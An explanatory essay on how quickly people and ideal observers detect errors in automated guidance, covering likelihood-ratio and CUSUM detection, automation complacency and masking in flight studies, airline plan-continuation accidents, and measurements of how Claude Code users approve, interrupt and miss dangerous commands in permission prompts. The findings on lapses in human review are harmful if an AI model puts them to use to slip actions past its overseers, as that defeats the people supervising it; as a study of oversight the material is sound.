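Suppose a route planner chooses a wrong road on one journey in 1,000, so the prior odds of being on a wrong road are 1 to 999. Every few minutes the driver compares a landmark, such as a church or a bridge, with what the map shows. The landmark matches 95% of the time on the right road and still matches 60% of the time on a wrong one, because many roads have a church or a bridge. A mismatch is therefore eight times as likely on a wrong road (40% against 5%) and multiplies the odds by 8. A match multiplies them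 by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63.

In natural logarithms, a mismatch adds 2.08 to the total and a match subtracts 0.46. On the wrong road the average change per check is

0.4 × 2.08 − 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.556

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much information a check provides. The total has to rise by log 999, or 6.91, to move the odds from 1:999 to even, which takes about 6.91/0.556 = 12.4 checks.

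An independent check can be much more informative. Suppose the driver compares the road number with a paper map. The two match 99% of the time on the right road and 10% of the time on the wrong one.

| | Landmark | Paper map |
|---|---|---|
| A match multiplies the odds by | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| A mismatch multiplies the odds by | 8 | 90 |
| Average information per check on the wrong road | 0.556 | 3.82 |
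| Checks needed to reach even odds | About 12 | About 2 |

The division is an approximation based on Wald's equation, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky use to study how long such totals take to cross a threshold:

average step × average number of steps = distance to threshold + average overshoot

The *overshoot* is how far the last step carries the total past the threshold. Leaving it out gives

number of checks ≈ distance to threshold ÷ average information per check

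Overshoot matters a little here, because the odds rise only in jumps of eight. Lorden proved an upper limit on the average overshoot, which means that finding the error from landmarks would take at most 18 checks on average. Working through the possible sequences gives an average of about 14. Four mismatches in a row would be enough, but about one wrong journey in five needs more than 18 checks.

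The ideal observer also has to know the percentages, which strongly affect the estimate. If 80% of landmarks matched on the wrong road instead of 60%, the estimate would rise from 12 checks to 49. Nobody knows these percentages precisely for a real road, so the benchmark for a real journey can only be rough.

The other main assumption is that the checks are independent, so that one mismatch doesn't make the next more likely for some unrelated reason. An old map breaks this assumption, because a driver on the right road might find several landmarks missing in a row. Some of the mathematics, including the main result on delay in *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026), applies only to independent observations.

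### Errors that begin partway through

The example so far assumes that the planner is wrong from the start, but many advisers are right for hours and then go wrong. Evidence from before the error began should not count in their favour afterwards. On the right road, checking 100 landmarks would lower the running total by about 33 on average. If the planner then made a mistake, an observer who kept that total would need about 60 more checks to bring it back to its starting value.

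The statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple remedy in 1954, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM rule. The observer adds up log-likelihood ratios as before, but sets the total back to zero whenever it becomes negative. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) gives the rule in a form equivalent to this:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + log-likelihood ratio)

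A long run of matches then leaves no more credit than a fresh start would. A driver to whom the planner has seemed right all morning has learned something about how often it makes mistakes, but very little about whether it made one five minutes ago.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked how quickly any rule could detect a change without raising too many false alarms. He measured each rule by its average delay in the worst case and found the limit that the best rules approach as false alarms become rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible delay by this measure. The limit, in the form given by *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), resembles the earlier approximation:

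delay in checks ≈ log (average number of checks between false alarms) ÷ average information per check

A driver who checks the landmarks and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 checks should expect a delay of about 12 checks. Accepting only one per million doubles the delay to about 25 checks. Only a more informative check can shorten the delay without increasing false alarms.

### How sure to be before stopping

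Stopping at even odds makes sense only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and usually they aren't. A needless stop might delay the driver by a few minutes, while continuing on the wrong road means missing the ferry.

Suppose that carrying on along a wrong road costs 50 times as much as a needless stop. Let *p* be the probability that the road is wrong, and count the cost of a needless stop as 1. Carrying on then has an expected cost of 50*p*, and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Stopping is cheaper when

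50*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p*/(1 − *p*) > 1/50

So the driver should stop once the odds that the road is wrong pass 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%. From the starting odds of 1 to 999, the log odds now have to rise by log(999/50), or 2.99, and the approximation gives an average of 2.99/0.556 = 5.4 landmarks. The true average is closer to seven because the odds overshoot the threshold. Two mismatches among the first four landmarks are enough to justify stopping.

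Most of these stops will be unnecessary. A driver who stops when the odds of being on the wrong road are exactly 1 to 50 will be on the right road 50 times out of 51, but stopping is still the better choice. This can make a good rule look bad, because the driver remembers all the unnecessary stops.

The calculation treats the decision as final, but a driver with time to spare can check another landmark before deciding. If landmarks come every three minutes and the last safe turning point is 30 minutes after the wrong turn, as in the drive to the ferry, the driver passes ten landmarks before reaching that point.

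| Rule | Wrong roads caught in time | Needless stops per 1,000 journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at even odds | 41% | Fewer than 1 |
| Stop as soon as the odds pass 1 to 50 | 85% | About 21 |
| Wait for the tenth landmark, then stop if the odds are above 1 to 50 | 83% | About 11 |

Waiting for the tenth landmark catches nearly as many errors as stopping at the first sign of trouble, with about half the needless stops. This works only because waiting does no added harm until the last safe turning point. Waiting would be a poor rule for an agent that might be deleting files in the meantime.

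In 1963, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a version of the problem of when to act on a change if every moment of delay does harm. In his version, the change is equally likely to begin at each step if it hasn't already begun. Karunamuni and Zhang recount in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* that the best rule is to stop as soon as the probability that the change has happened exceeds a fixed level.

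### Why a reliable adviser's errors take longer to find

When the adviser is more reliable, the prior odds of an error are lower, so the total has to rise further. The table below uses the same approximation, so its fractions are averages that ignore overshoot.

| Planner chooses a wrong road on | Landmarks to reach even odds | Landmarks to reach odds of 1 to 50 | Paper-map checks to reach even odds |
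|---|---|---|---|
| 1 journey in 10 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 journey in 100 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 journey in 1,000 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 journey in 10,000 | 16.6 | 9.5 | 2.4 |

Each tenfold reduction in the planner's error rate adds about four landmarks to the delay. The ideal observer looks at every landmark with the same care, so some of the extra delay with good automation would remain even if people's attention never slipped. If a planner is wrong on one journey in ten, the odds of an error are above the threshold of 1 to 50 from the start, so anyone using that threshold should check its advice before setting off.

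A planner that errs less often still takes the driver past fewer landmarks on wrong roads overall, even though each error lasts longer. In 1,000 journeys, a planner that errs once in 100 puts the driver on ten wrong roads for about eight landmarks each, or 83 in total. A planner that errs once in 1,000 puts the driver on one wrong road for about 12 landmarks.

More checks don't always help, however. Suppose the driver mounts a second screen that takes its route from the same planner. The two screens agree whether the planner is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the driver learns nothing about the route by comparing them, however often he does it. The *Royal Majesty*'s alarm had this flaw once it was comparing two dead-reckoning positions.

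A worthless check does harm if people think it is independent. If the driver treated ten agreements between the screens as ten matching landmarks, odds of 1 to 999 would appear to fall to about 1 to 99,000. The driver would then need two or three more real mismatches than before to become suspicious.

### How people compare with the ideal observer

Psychologists have tested people on simple versions of this problem since the 1960s. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), a computer drew balls one at a time from an urn that held mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the mixture in each urn, so they had enough information to work out the correct answer.

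In the first experiment, 40 people played 18 rounds of ten draws. After each draw, they estimated the probability that a switch had occurred. The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% to 20%. The urns ranged from a *noisy* 60/40 mixture, in which a blue ball is weak evidence of a switch, to a *precise* 90/10 mixture. If the first ball is blue, the probability that a switch has occurred is about 3% with the noisiest urns and the lowest chance of a switch, but 69% with the most precise urns and the highest chance.

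People responded to these differences far too little. In what Massey and Wu call *system neglect*, people focus mainly on the signal and too little on the system that produced it. As a result, they tend to under-react when changes are common and signals are precise, because a single blue ball should then change their minds a lot. They tend to over-react when changes are rare and signals are noisy, because the same ball should then hardly change their minds.

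How much people under-react or over-react overall also depends on the task. In the first experiment, where they gave estimates, they under-reacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of settings. A blue ball typically raised their estimate by about 8 percentage points when it should have raised it by about 16. In the third experiment, 50 students earned 9 cents each time they correctly guessed the colour of the next ball. They changed their guesses too often, on 16% of draws compared with 11% for the ideal observer. Massey and Wu suggest that people giving estimates adjust their last number too little, whereas people guessing a colour can't make a small adjustment.

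The guesses also show how much evidence people needed before they acted. An ideal observer would guess blue once a switch was more likely than not. Participants first guessed blue when the real probability of a switch was only 11% on average in the noisiest setting with the rarest changes, but waited until it was 90% in the most precise setting with the most frequent changes.

Some of that contrast comes from the design. In the precise setting, one blue ball raises the probability from well below a half to about 70%, so even an ideal observer would never switch at exactly 50%. In the noisy setting, an ideal observer would need seven blue balls in a row from the start. Few rounds contain such a run, so a guess of blue there was almost certainly too early. But these effects are too small to explain why people waited for 90% in one setting and acted at 11% in the other. A second experiment,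 with 32 students, used sequences with nearly the same correct final probability in every setting, and system neglect still appeared.

Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) measured this distortion in a replication, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, which gave 30 people a similar task in a brain scanner. On average, participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%. They treated evidence worth 9 to 1 as if it were worth 3.5 to 1, and evidence worth 1.5 to 1 as if it were worth about 2 to 1. With a 10% chance of a switch and 9 to 1 evidence, a first blue ball should raise the probability of a switch to 50%, but with these average distortions it would raise it to only about 20%. With a 1% chance and 1.5 to 1 evidence, the probability should be 1.5% after the first blue ball, but it would be about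 7%.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes the same split, and links over-reaction to beliefs that change more than the signals justify. A driver with these tendencies would read too much into a single odd church, which is a weak signal, and give too little weight to the paper map, which is a strong one.

People also misjudge evidence that builds up slowly. Massey and Wu describe earlier work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on a coin that favours one side, either heads or tails, and lands on it 70% of the time. Four heads in five tosses seem more convincing than 32 in 60, but the longer run is slightly stronger evidence of a bias towards heads, because the strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the number of heads and tails, which is four in the longer run and three in the shorter. A driver may likewise dismiss a long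 record with slightly too many mismatches because no part of it looks dramatic.

The consequences of a mistake may also influence people less than they should. In a 1979 experiment that Massey and Wu review, Barry and Pitz changed the payoffs for detecting a change and found that people behaved much the same. If that holds outside the laboratory, telling a driver that the ferry is the last one of the day may do little to make them turn round on weaker evidence.

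People in the experiments sometimes became suspicious of the adviser too soon, rather than trusting it for too long. This happened in the setting most like following a good route planner, where errors are rare and most landmarks are weak cues.

The experiments also removed several of the usual causes of delay. The balls appeared in plain view, and participants had to respond to every one. They knew exactly how likely a switch was, and they could change their minds without losing anything they had built up. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, by contrast, had to notice the "SOL" on the GPS screen for themselves.

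## Why people check less after advice has been right

A ship's officer or a programmer supervising an agent decides when to check the guidance, and usually has other work to do. Each time it turns out to be right, checking again seems a little less necessary. Much of the research on how this affects people's chances of catching the next error has used flight simulators.

### A half-hour flight with an imperfect monitor

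In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people each fly four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine kept changing. Some of those with a constant routine had a consistently poor one, so the routine's quality alone doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps people settle on a way of dividing their attention and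 revise it only when something changes.

When watching the systems was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They did badly only when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a similar experiment. Participants who monitored the engine themselves while steering and managing fuel detected 70% of its malfunctions. When automation monitored the engine, they detected less than 40%, and pilots detected less than 60%. In another experiment, people caught a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more reliable.

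Most real automation rarely fails, so in 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with a single failure. People missed it more often when it came late in a session than when it came early. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Flying the aircraft or watching it

If people monitor automation poorly, they might detect failures better by doing the task manually. Ephrath and Young (1981) compared the two roles in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* and found opposite results in different tasks. Van den Eijkel (2023) describes their experiments in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*.

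The first experiment used a tracking task, in which a person watches an error on a screen and keeps correcting it. During the task, the object under control began to respond differently, and participants had to report the change. Those in control noticed in about one second, while those who only watched took three to five times as long. A third group moved the controls and thought they were steering, but the screen was replaying someone else's errors. This group took about 50% longer than the people who were actually in control.

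Ephrath and Young attributed the advantage to *proprioception*, the sense of one's own movements and of the forces on one's hands. A person who pushes as usual and gets an unusual response has a cue that the screen alone can't provide.

The second task was a landing approach in a mock-up of a Boeing cockpit, starting 12 miles from the runway. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways movement, its vertical movement, both or neither. On some approaches, a fault slowly led the aircraft off course. This time the pilots detected faults sooner when the autopilot controlled the affected axis, and every fault they missed was in an axis they flew by hand.

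Workload is one reason. Ephrath and Curry's *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (1977), which reported the initial findings, found that pilots' workload was lowest when they only monitored and highest when they were actively flying. Another possible reason is that pilots flying by hand were following a *flight director*, a display that shows where to steer, and in these trials it was wrong. They could feel how the aircraft was responding, but not whether they were steering it to the right place. Similarly, a driver following a route planner can feel a flat tyre through the wheel, but not that the port is in the other direction.

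Later experiments by Kessel and Wickens, which Gawron also reviews, again found that people noticed changes faster when they were steering than when they were watching. Mental arithmetic impaired detection for those watching, while a second tracking task impaired it for those steering, which fits the idea that the two roles rely on different kinds of cue. To the researchers' surprise, people detected changes just as well without resistance in the joystick, so it is unclear exactly what the hands contribute.

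To reconcile these findings, William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps a person detect failures only when the work itself provides cues to them and leaves enough attention free to use those cues. Otherwise, it just adds to the person's workload. That seems right for simple tracking and difficult landings, and it means giving people more to do does not always make them more attentive.

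### When the automation hides the fault

A person who only watches a system relies on visible effects to notice a fault. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, pilots missed 5 of 216 autopilot failures that made the aircraft drift, but 39 of 216 in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft. Without a warning light, they took an average of 7 seconds to detect the first kind of failure and 16 seconds to detect the second.

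Automation that works as designed can compensate for a fault and hide its symptoms, which is called *masking*. In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power at 41,000 feet. While the crew tried to restart it, the uneven thrust pushed the aircraft toward a roll and the autopilot steered against it. The aircraft stayed level, but it was slowing down and the autopilot was approaching the limit of what it could correct. When the captain disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

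The crew knew about the engine, but the autopilot had hidden how close they were to losing control. Van den Eijkel argues that a pilot flying by hand would have felt the need to steer further and further to one side. Similarly, US guidance on flying small aircraft in icy conditions advises pilots to consider not using the autopilot when any ice is visible, because the autopilot may mask changes they would otherwise feel through the controls.

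Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested masking with 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft. The researchers told the pilots that the study was about the simulator's realism, so that they would not look for faults. Each pilot faced two gradual problems, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. In one, ice built up and made the nose rise, and in the other, the left engine lost power over a minute.

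| | On autopilot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the icing | 77.7 seconds | 69.8 seconds |
| Pilots who noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Average time to notice the engine failure | 20.4 seconds | 20.8 seconds |
| Pilots who first noticed the engine failure from a pressure gauge | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The eight-second difference for icing narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058), so it is only weak evidence that masking delays detection. Icing produced no obvious sign on the displays, but the engine failure did, and the researchers think pilots on autopilot had more attention to spare for the gauges. Both results fit Rouse's suggestion.

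With the autopilot on, the pilots still had a cue to the icing, because the control column moved forward as the autopilot corrected the aircraft's pitch. Of the thirteen pilots with their hands on the column, two noticed the problem only after the stall had begun, compared with six of the seven whose hands were elsewhere. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have been more attentive anyway. But holding the column takes little effort, and some of their employers already recommend it below 10,000 feet. It would not work in aircraft whose controls stay still while the autopilot flies, as they do in many newer designs.

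Two pilots flying by hand also noticed the icing only when the plane stalled. They had apparently been correcting the rising nose without realizing it, so a person can mask a fault too.

### Missed checks on ordinary flights

In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) studied routine flights rather than simulator sessions, where pilots know that someone is watching them and that something may go wrong. Berman sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and tried to record every departure from procedure, however small.

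He counted 391 lapses in monitoring, about 6.5 per flight. More than half were late or missing callouts, most often "1,000 feet to go", which a pilot should announce as the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude. Pilots also skipped 113 required verifications, and crews caught only one of these omissions. On checklists, one of the two most common lapses was responding without looking at the item.

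Crews caught or discussed 6% of monitoring lapses, compared with 35% of deviations in the main procedures, such as setting up the aircraft's systems. A wrongly set system may have visible effects that a skipped check does not. When monitoring, captains caught 28% of the other pilot's deviations of all kinds, while first officers caught 12%. Dismukes and Berman note that a first officer who keeps mentioning small lapses may create tension in the cockpit.

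The researchers traced the consequences on about half the flights and found that 89% of deviations had no discernible outcome. When a pilot forgot to call "1,000 feet to go", the autopilot levelled off at the right altitude anyway. Skipping a check saves a little effort and rarely has a visible consequence, so it can easily become a habit. But some omissions were more serious. Pilots left out callouts on 11 approaches that did not meet the standards for a stable landing, and eight of these remained unstable beyond the final point for correcting them.

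Airline crews have an enormous number of things to check on a flight, so these counts do not necessarily mean they were careless. Dismukes and Berman estimate that the error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%.

Pilots can also look at an instrument while thinking about something else. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, led a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task. According to Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), Casner concluded that pilots "get invited into the lull" when things go to plan. The frequent questions probably kept them more alert than usual. When the experimenters made instruments fail, the pilots were fairly good at noticing a problem but less good at identifying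 it.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

It may be sensible to look less often at something reliable. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers were inferring complacency from missed failures without establishing how often people should have looked. Someone watching several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so some misses are unavoidable.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect of sensible behaviour can be. Suppose an agent works continuously, and a check takes three minutes (0.05 hours) and always reveals an error if there is one. Each hour that an error goes unnoticed creates an hour of rework. If the user checks every *T* hours, an error will on average have lasted *T*/2 hours when they find it. Then

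hours lost per hour of work ≈ 0.05/*T* + (errors per hour) × *T*/2

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the cost of rework. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(0.1 ÷ errors per hour)

| Average time between errors | Best interval between checks | Average detection delay | Hours lost per 1,000 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100 |
| 40 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour | 50 |
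| 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | 10 |

With the most reliable agent, a user who checks at the best interval still finds errors ten times later than with the least reliable one, but loses a tenth as much time overall. This delay adds to the effect of prior odds, since here a single check is enough to tell whether there is an error. Telling this user to check more often would only waste their time, but making each check quicker would help. If a check took 45 seconds instead of three minutes, the best interval would be half as long.

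The calculation depends on harm growing steadily, which it often doesn't. The *Royal Majesty*'s false position did little damage for 33 hours and then put the ship on a shoal. In a case like that, checking before entering dangerous water makes more sense than checking at regular intervals.

The user also has to know the error rate, which is hard to estimate from advice that seemed good but that nobody checked. Suppose someone has received 300 answers from a chatbot, checked 30 and found no errors. If one answer in ten were wrong, 30 correct answers in a row would still occur about 4% of the time. Checking all 300 and finding no errors would be equally strong evidence against a much lower error rate, about one in 100. But the user may remember 300 good answers either way, because an error that nobody finds looks like a success. A person can therefore check often enough for the error rate they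 believe in and still check far too little for the actual one.

To tell complacency from sensible sampling, researchers would need to know how often errors occur, how much harm a missed error does, how much effort a check takes, and where people look. Eye trackers can record glances at instruments, and software can log which files someone opens. Researchers could then compare these records with the best checking schedule. They could also make the adviser less reliable partway through, or make missed errors more harmful, and see how quickly people start checking more.

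The existing results fit neither view perfectly. People caught failures well when they had nothing else to do and caught fewer when the automation was more reliable, as we would expect if they were dividing their attention sensibly. It is harder to explain this way why people did poorly in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment when the automation's reliability stayed constant, because some of them had good reason to distrust it. The finding that practice does not cure complacency could fit either view, since practice would not change how often people check if they were already checking about the right amount.

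### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Software companies can now observe these habits in large numbers of people. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users by default to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

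Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of *turns* (the periods from when the agent starts working to when it stops), while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. If so, users who approve fewer actions individually aren't necessarily overseeing the agent less.

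That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same numbers. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so some interruptions may just replace refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more input. Their turns may also be longer, in which case they could interrupt a larger share of turns while stepping in less often per hour.

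Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching an error. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had received enough help to carry on alone. The study did not measure how many errors the agent made, how many users caught, or how long they took to catch them. It shows that people supervise an agent differently as they gain experience, but not whether they get better or worse at finding its mistakes.

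Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment that did measure what people caught. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

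The dangerous request came after a long run of harmless ones, which resembles the 1996 finding about single failures late in a session. But even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue or growing trust within the session cannot explain most of the misses. Some testers may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve". They also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which could make them less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check.

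Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. It doesn't show that people are better at finding errors in plans, because a user may reject a sound plan when they want something else.

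## Why pilots continue a plan when the signs turn against it

Pilots sometimes notice that conditions have changed but carry on with the original plan. *Pressing the Approach* (Berman and Dismukes, 2006), a Flight Safety Foundation article, reports signs of plan continuation in at least nine of the 19 airline accidents examined in a NASA study. A foundation task force had earlier found what pilots call "press-on-itis" in 42% of the accidents and incidents it reviewed.

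Berman and Dismukes think that almost any experienced pilot, knowing only what each crew in these accidents knew at each moment, could have made similar errors. Recklessness therefore doesn't explain the accidents well. One of their main examples is American Airlines Flight 1420, which landed in a thunderstorm at Little Rock, Arkansas, on 1 June 1999. It ran off the runway at high speed, and 11 people died, including the captain.

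### Flight 1420, decision by decision

The flight left Dallas/Fort Worth at 22:40, more than two hours late. *Human Error or System Error* (Dismukes, 2009) describes what the crew learned on the way and how they responded.

| Time | What the crew learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 22:54 | The airline's dispatcher reports storms to the left and right but none at Little Rock, and suggests hurrying | They conclude from their radar that the storms are about 15 miles from the airport and that they have time to land |
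| 23:39 | The controller reports a change of wind, then warns of different winds at three places around the airport | They ask to land on runway 4R instead of 22L |
| Next few minutes | The turn towards the new runway points their weather radar away from the airport for seven minutes | They try to land quickly by sight, ahead of the storm |
| 23:44 | They lose sight of the airport | They ask for an instrument approach with a short, tight route |
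| 23:47 | The controller reports wind from 350 degrees at 30 knots, gusting to 45 | The first officer reads it back as 45 knots from 030 degrees, and the controller does not correct him |
| 23:50 | The runway disappears in heavy rain and then reappears | They land |

The plan was reasonable when the crew made it. Airline crews routinely fly between storms, and nobody could have known then whether the aircraft would reach the airport before the storm did.

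The change of runway was sensible too. A runway's number gives its heading in tens of degrees, so the new wind, from 330 degrees, would have come slightly from behind on 22L but came from ahead and to the left on 4R. However, the change meant flying round for a new approach while the storm moved closer. The pilots discussed whether the wind was within the legal limits for landing but, according to Dismukes, never discussed abandoning the approach.

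The first officer's slip at 23:47 made the wind seem much safer than it was. Pilots care most about the crosswind, the part of the wind that pushes an aircraft sideways:

crosswind = wind speed × sine of the angle between the wind and the runway

The reported wind was at about 50 degrees to the runway, which gave a crosswind of 23 knots, or 34 in the gusts. The wind he read back was almost in line with the runway and would have given a crosswind of only 8 knots, well within the limit.

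Continuing also left the crew less able to reconsider. Berman and Dismukes call this *snowballing workload*, where a difficult approach takes up the attention pilots need to ask whether it will work. The two pilots had been awake for more than 16 hours and were extremely busy for the last two and a half minutes. The first officer forgot to arm the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft brake after landing, and the captain didn't notice.

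The clearest sign came last, when rain hid the runway and the captain said, "I can't see it." The first officer thought about telling him to *go around* (break off the landing and climb away), but if he spoke, it was too softly to hear. By then, a go-around would also have taken the aircraft through the thunderstorm. The last safe point to turn away had probably passed several minutes earlier, when the signs were weaker.

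### Misreading the situation or continuing regardless

Pilots may press on with a plan because they misread the situation, or because they read it correctly but choose the wrong course of action. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) draws this distinction and examines accidents from a set of 37 that the NTSB had attributed partly to crew behaviour, 25 of which involved errors in tactical decisions. Often the crew had continued with a plan while conditions were ambiguous or changing.

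Pilots can easily misread a situation that deteriorates gradually. Orasanu and Martin also count it as misreading when pilots see the weather accurately but underestimate its danger. Pilots may do this especially if they have landed safely in similar weather before.

Pilots who understand the danger may still have reasons to continue. A go-around uses fuel and time, passengers want to arrive, and colleagues may think less of a pilot who gives up. Berman and Dismukes add that people tend to accept a very small risk of disaster to avoid a smaller but certain loss.

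Both explanations may apply in the same cockpit. In March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 approached Burbank, California, far too high and too fast. The captain said afterwards that he had no idea the aircraft was going so fast. The first officer saw that it was outside the limits for a stable approach, but he said nothing because the captain was already doing all he could to correct it. They landed at 182 knots, more than 40 knots above the target speed, and the aircraft went through a fence at the end of the runway and across a street. Two passengers were seriously injured.

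The captain had apparently misread his speed, while the first officer had read the instruments correctly. But the first officer may have believed the captain would get the aircraft under control in time, in which case he misjudged the risk. Accident reports seldom settle such questions because they rely on what people remember thinking.

### What pilots thought they could see

Experiments can come closer to explaining why pilots continue, because the researchers know what the weather was and can ask pilots about it straight away. Several have looked at pilots who fly by sight and meet cloud or poor visibility. In the United States, such encounters accounted for only 2.5% of accidents in private and other non-airline flying between 1990 and 1997, but about 11% of the deaths.

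In *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, Wiegmann and Goh (2000) had 32 pilots from a university training programme fly a cross-country trip of about an hour in a desktop simulator. None was qualified to fly on instruments. About 45 minutes into the flight, the visibility dropped from five miles to two and the cloud base from 5,000 feet to 1,500. These conditions were below the minimum for flying by sight. The pilots had five minutes to decide what to do. Ten diverted and 22 carried on.

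The researchers then blanked the screen and asked the pilots about the weather. On average, those who had diverted estimated the visibility correctly, while those who had continued overestimated it by 1.4 miles, judging two miles to be nearly three and a half. The usual minimum in the United States is three miles, so many of the pilots who continued may have thought they were still within the rules. Both groups overestimated the height of the clouds by about 2,200 feet, so this error can't explain why they chose differently.

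The pilots who continued also rated their own skill slightly higher. A formula that combined visibility estimates with ratings of skill and past risk-taking classified 87% of the pilots correctly, but guessing that everyone would continue would have been right 69% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the pilots estimated the visibility after making their decision. Those who had flown on into poor visibility had a reason to remember it as better than it was, so their optimistic estimates could be a result of continuing rather than the cause.

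Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, varied when bad weather appeared during a flight. Pilots who met it early flew longer into it before diverting than pilots who met it late, and they also judged the weather more favourably. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pilots pressed on because of the time and effort they had already put into the flight. More experienced pilots tended to turn away sooner.

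Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that poor assessment of the weather and lack of experience explain at least part of the behaviour. Their result is stronger evidence for misreading the weather than the earlier comparison, because the researchers chose when the weather would change. It also counts against sunk costs as a motive in this kind of flight, but it doesn't rule out other motives, such as pride or the wish to get home.

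### What happens when continuing pays

Money can change decisions even when the evidence stays the same. In *The effects of emotion on pilot decision-making*, Causse, Dehais and colleagues (2013) showed 12 non-pilots a simplified landing instrument with two diamond-shaped markers. Landing was safe if both markers were near the centre and unsafe if they were far from it. In the uncertain trials, the markers were in between, and a landing had a 50% chance of success, which participants didn't know.

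In some runs, participants learned only whether each decision had been correct. In others, they also expected to gain or lose money:

| Decision | If landing would succeed | If landing would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Gain €5 | Lose €2 |
| Go around | Lose €5 | Lose €2 |

On the uncertain trials, participants chose to land 31% of the time without money at stake and 70% with it. Among six other people who did the task in a brain scanner, the rate rose from 46% to 66%. In a related experiment, 19 pilots also made riskier decisions when money was at stake, particularly when the markers were ambiguous (*Reward and Uncertainty Favor Risky Decision-Making in Pilots*, 2011).

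The payments made landing very attractive. If *p* is the chance that a landing succeeds, the average result in euros is

land: 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 2

go around: −5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = −3*p* − 2

Landing paid €10*p* more on average than going around, where *p* was the chance of landing safely, so going around could never pay more, even when a crash was certain. On the uncertain trials, landing paid €5 more on average. Participants who landed were responding sensibly to the payments, although the researchers had told them that safety was essential. Causse and colleagues explain that they wanted to imitate real flying, where a go-around always has a downside and a crash is unlikely. However, a real crash is far worse than a go-around, while in their task the penalty was smaller for a crash than for an unnecessary go-around.

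The experiment therefore shows that incentives can make people more willing to land when the signs are ambiguous, but not that incentives make pilots too willing to land. It also doesn't show whether the money changed how people judged the markers, since nobody asked them to estimate the chance of success.

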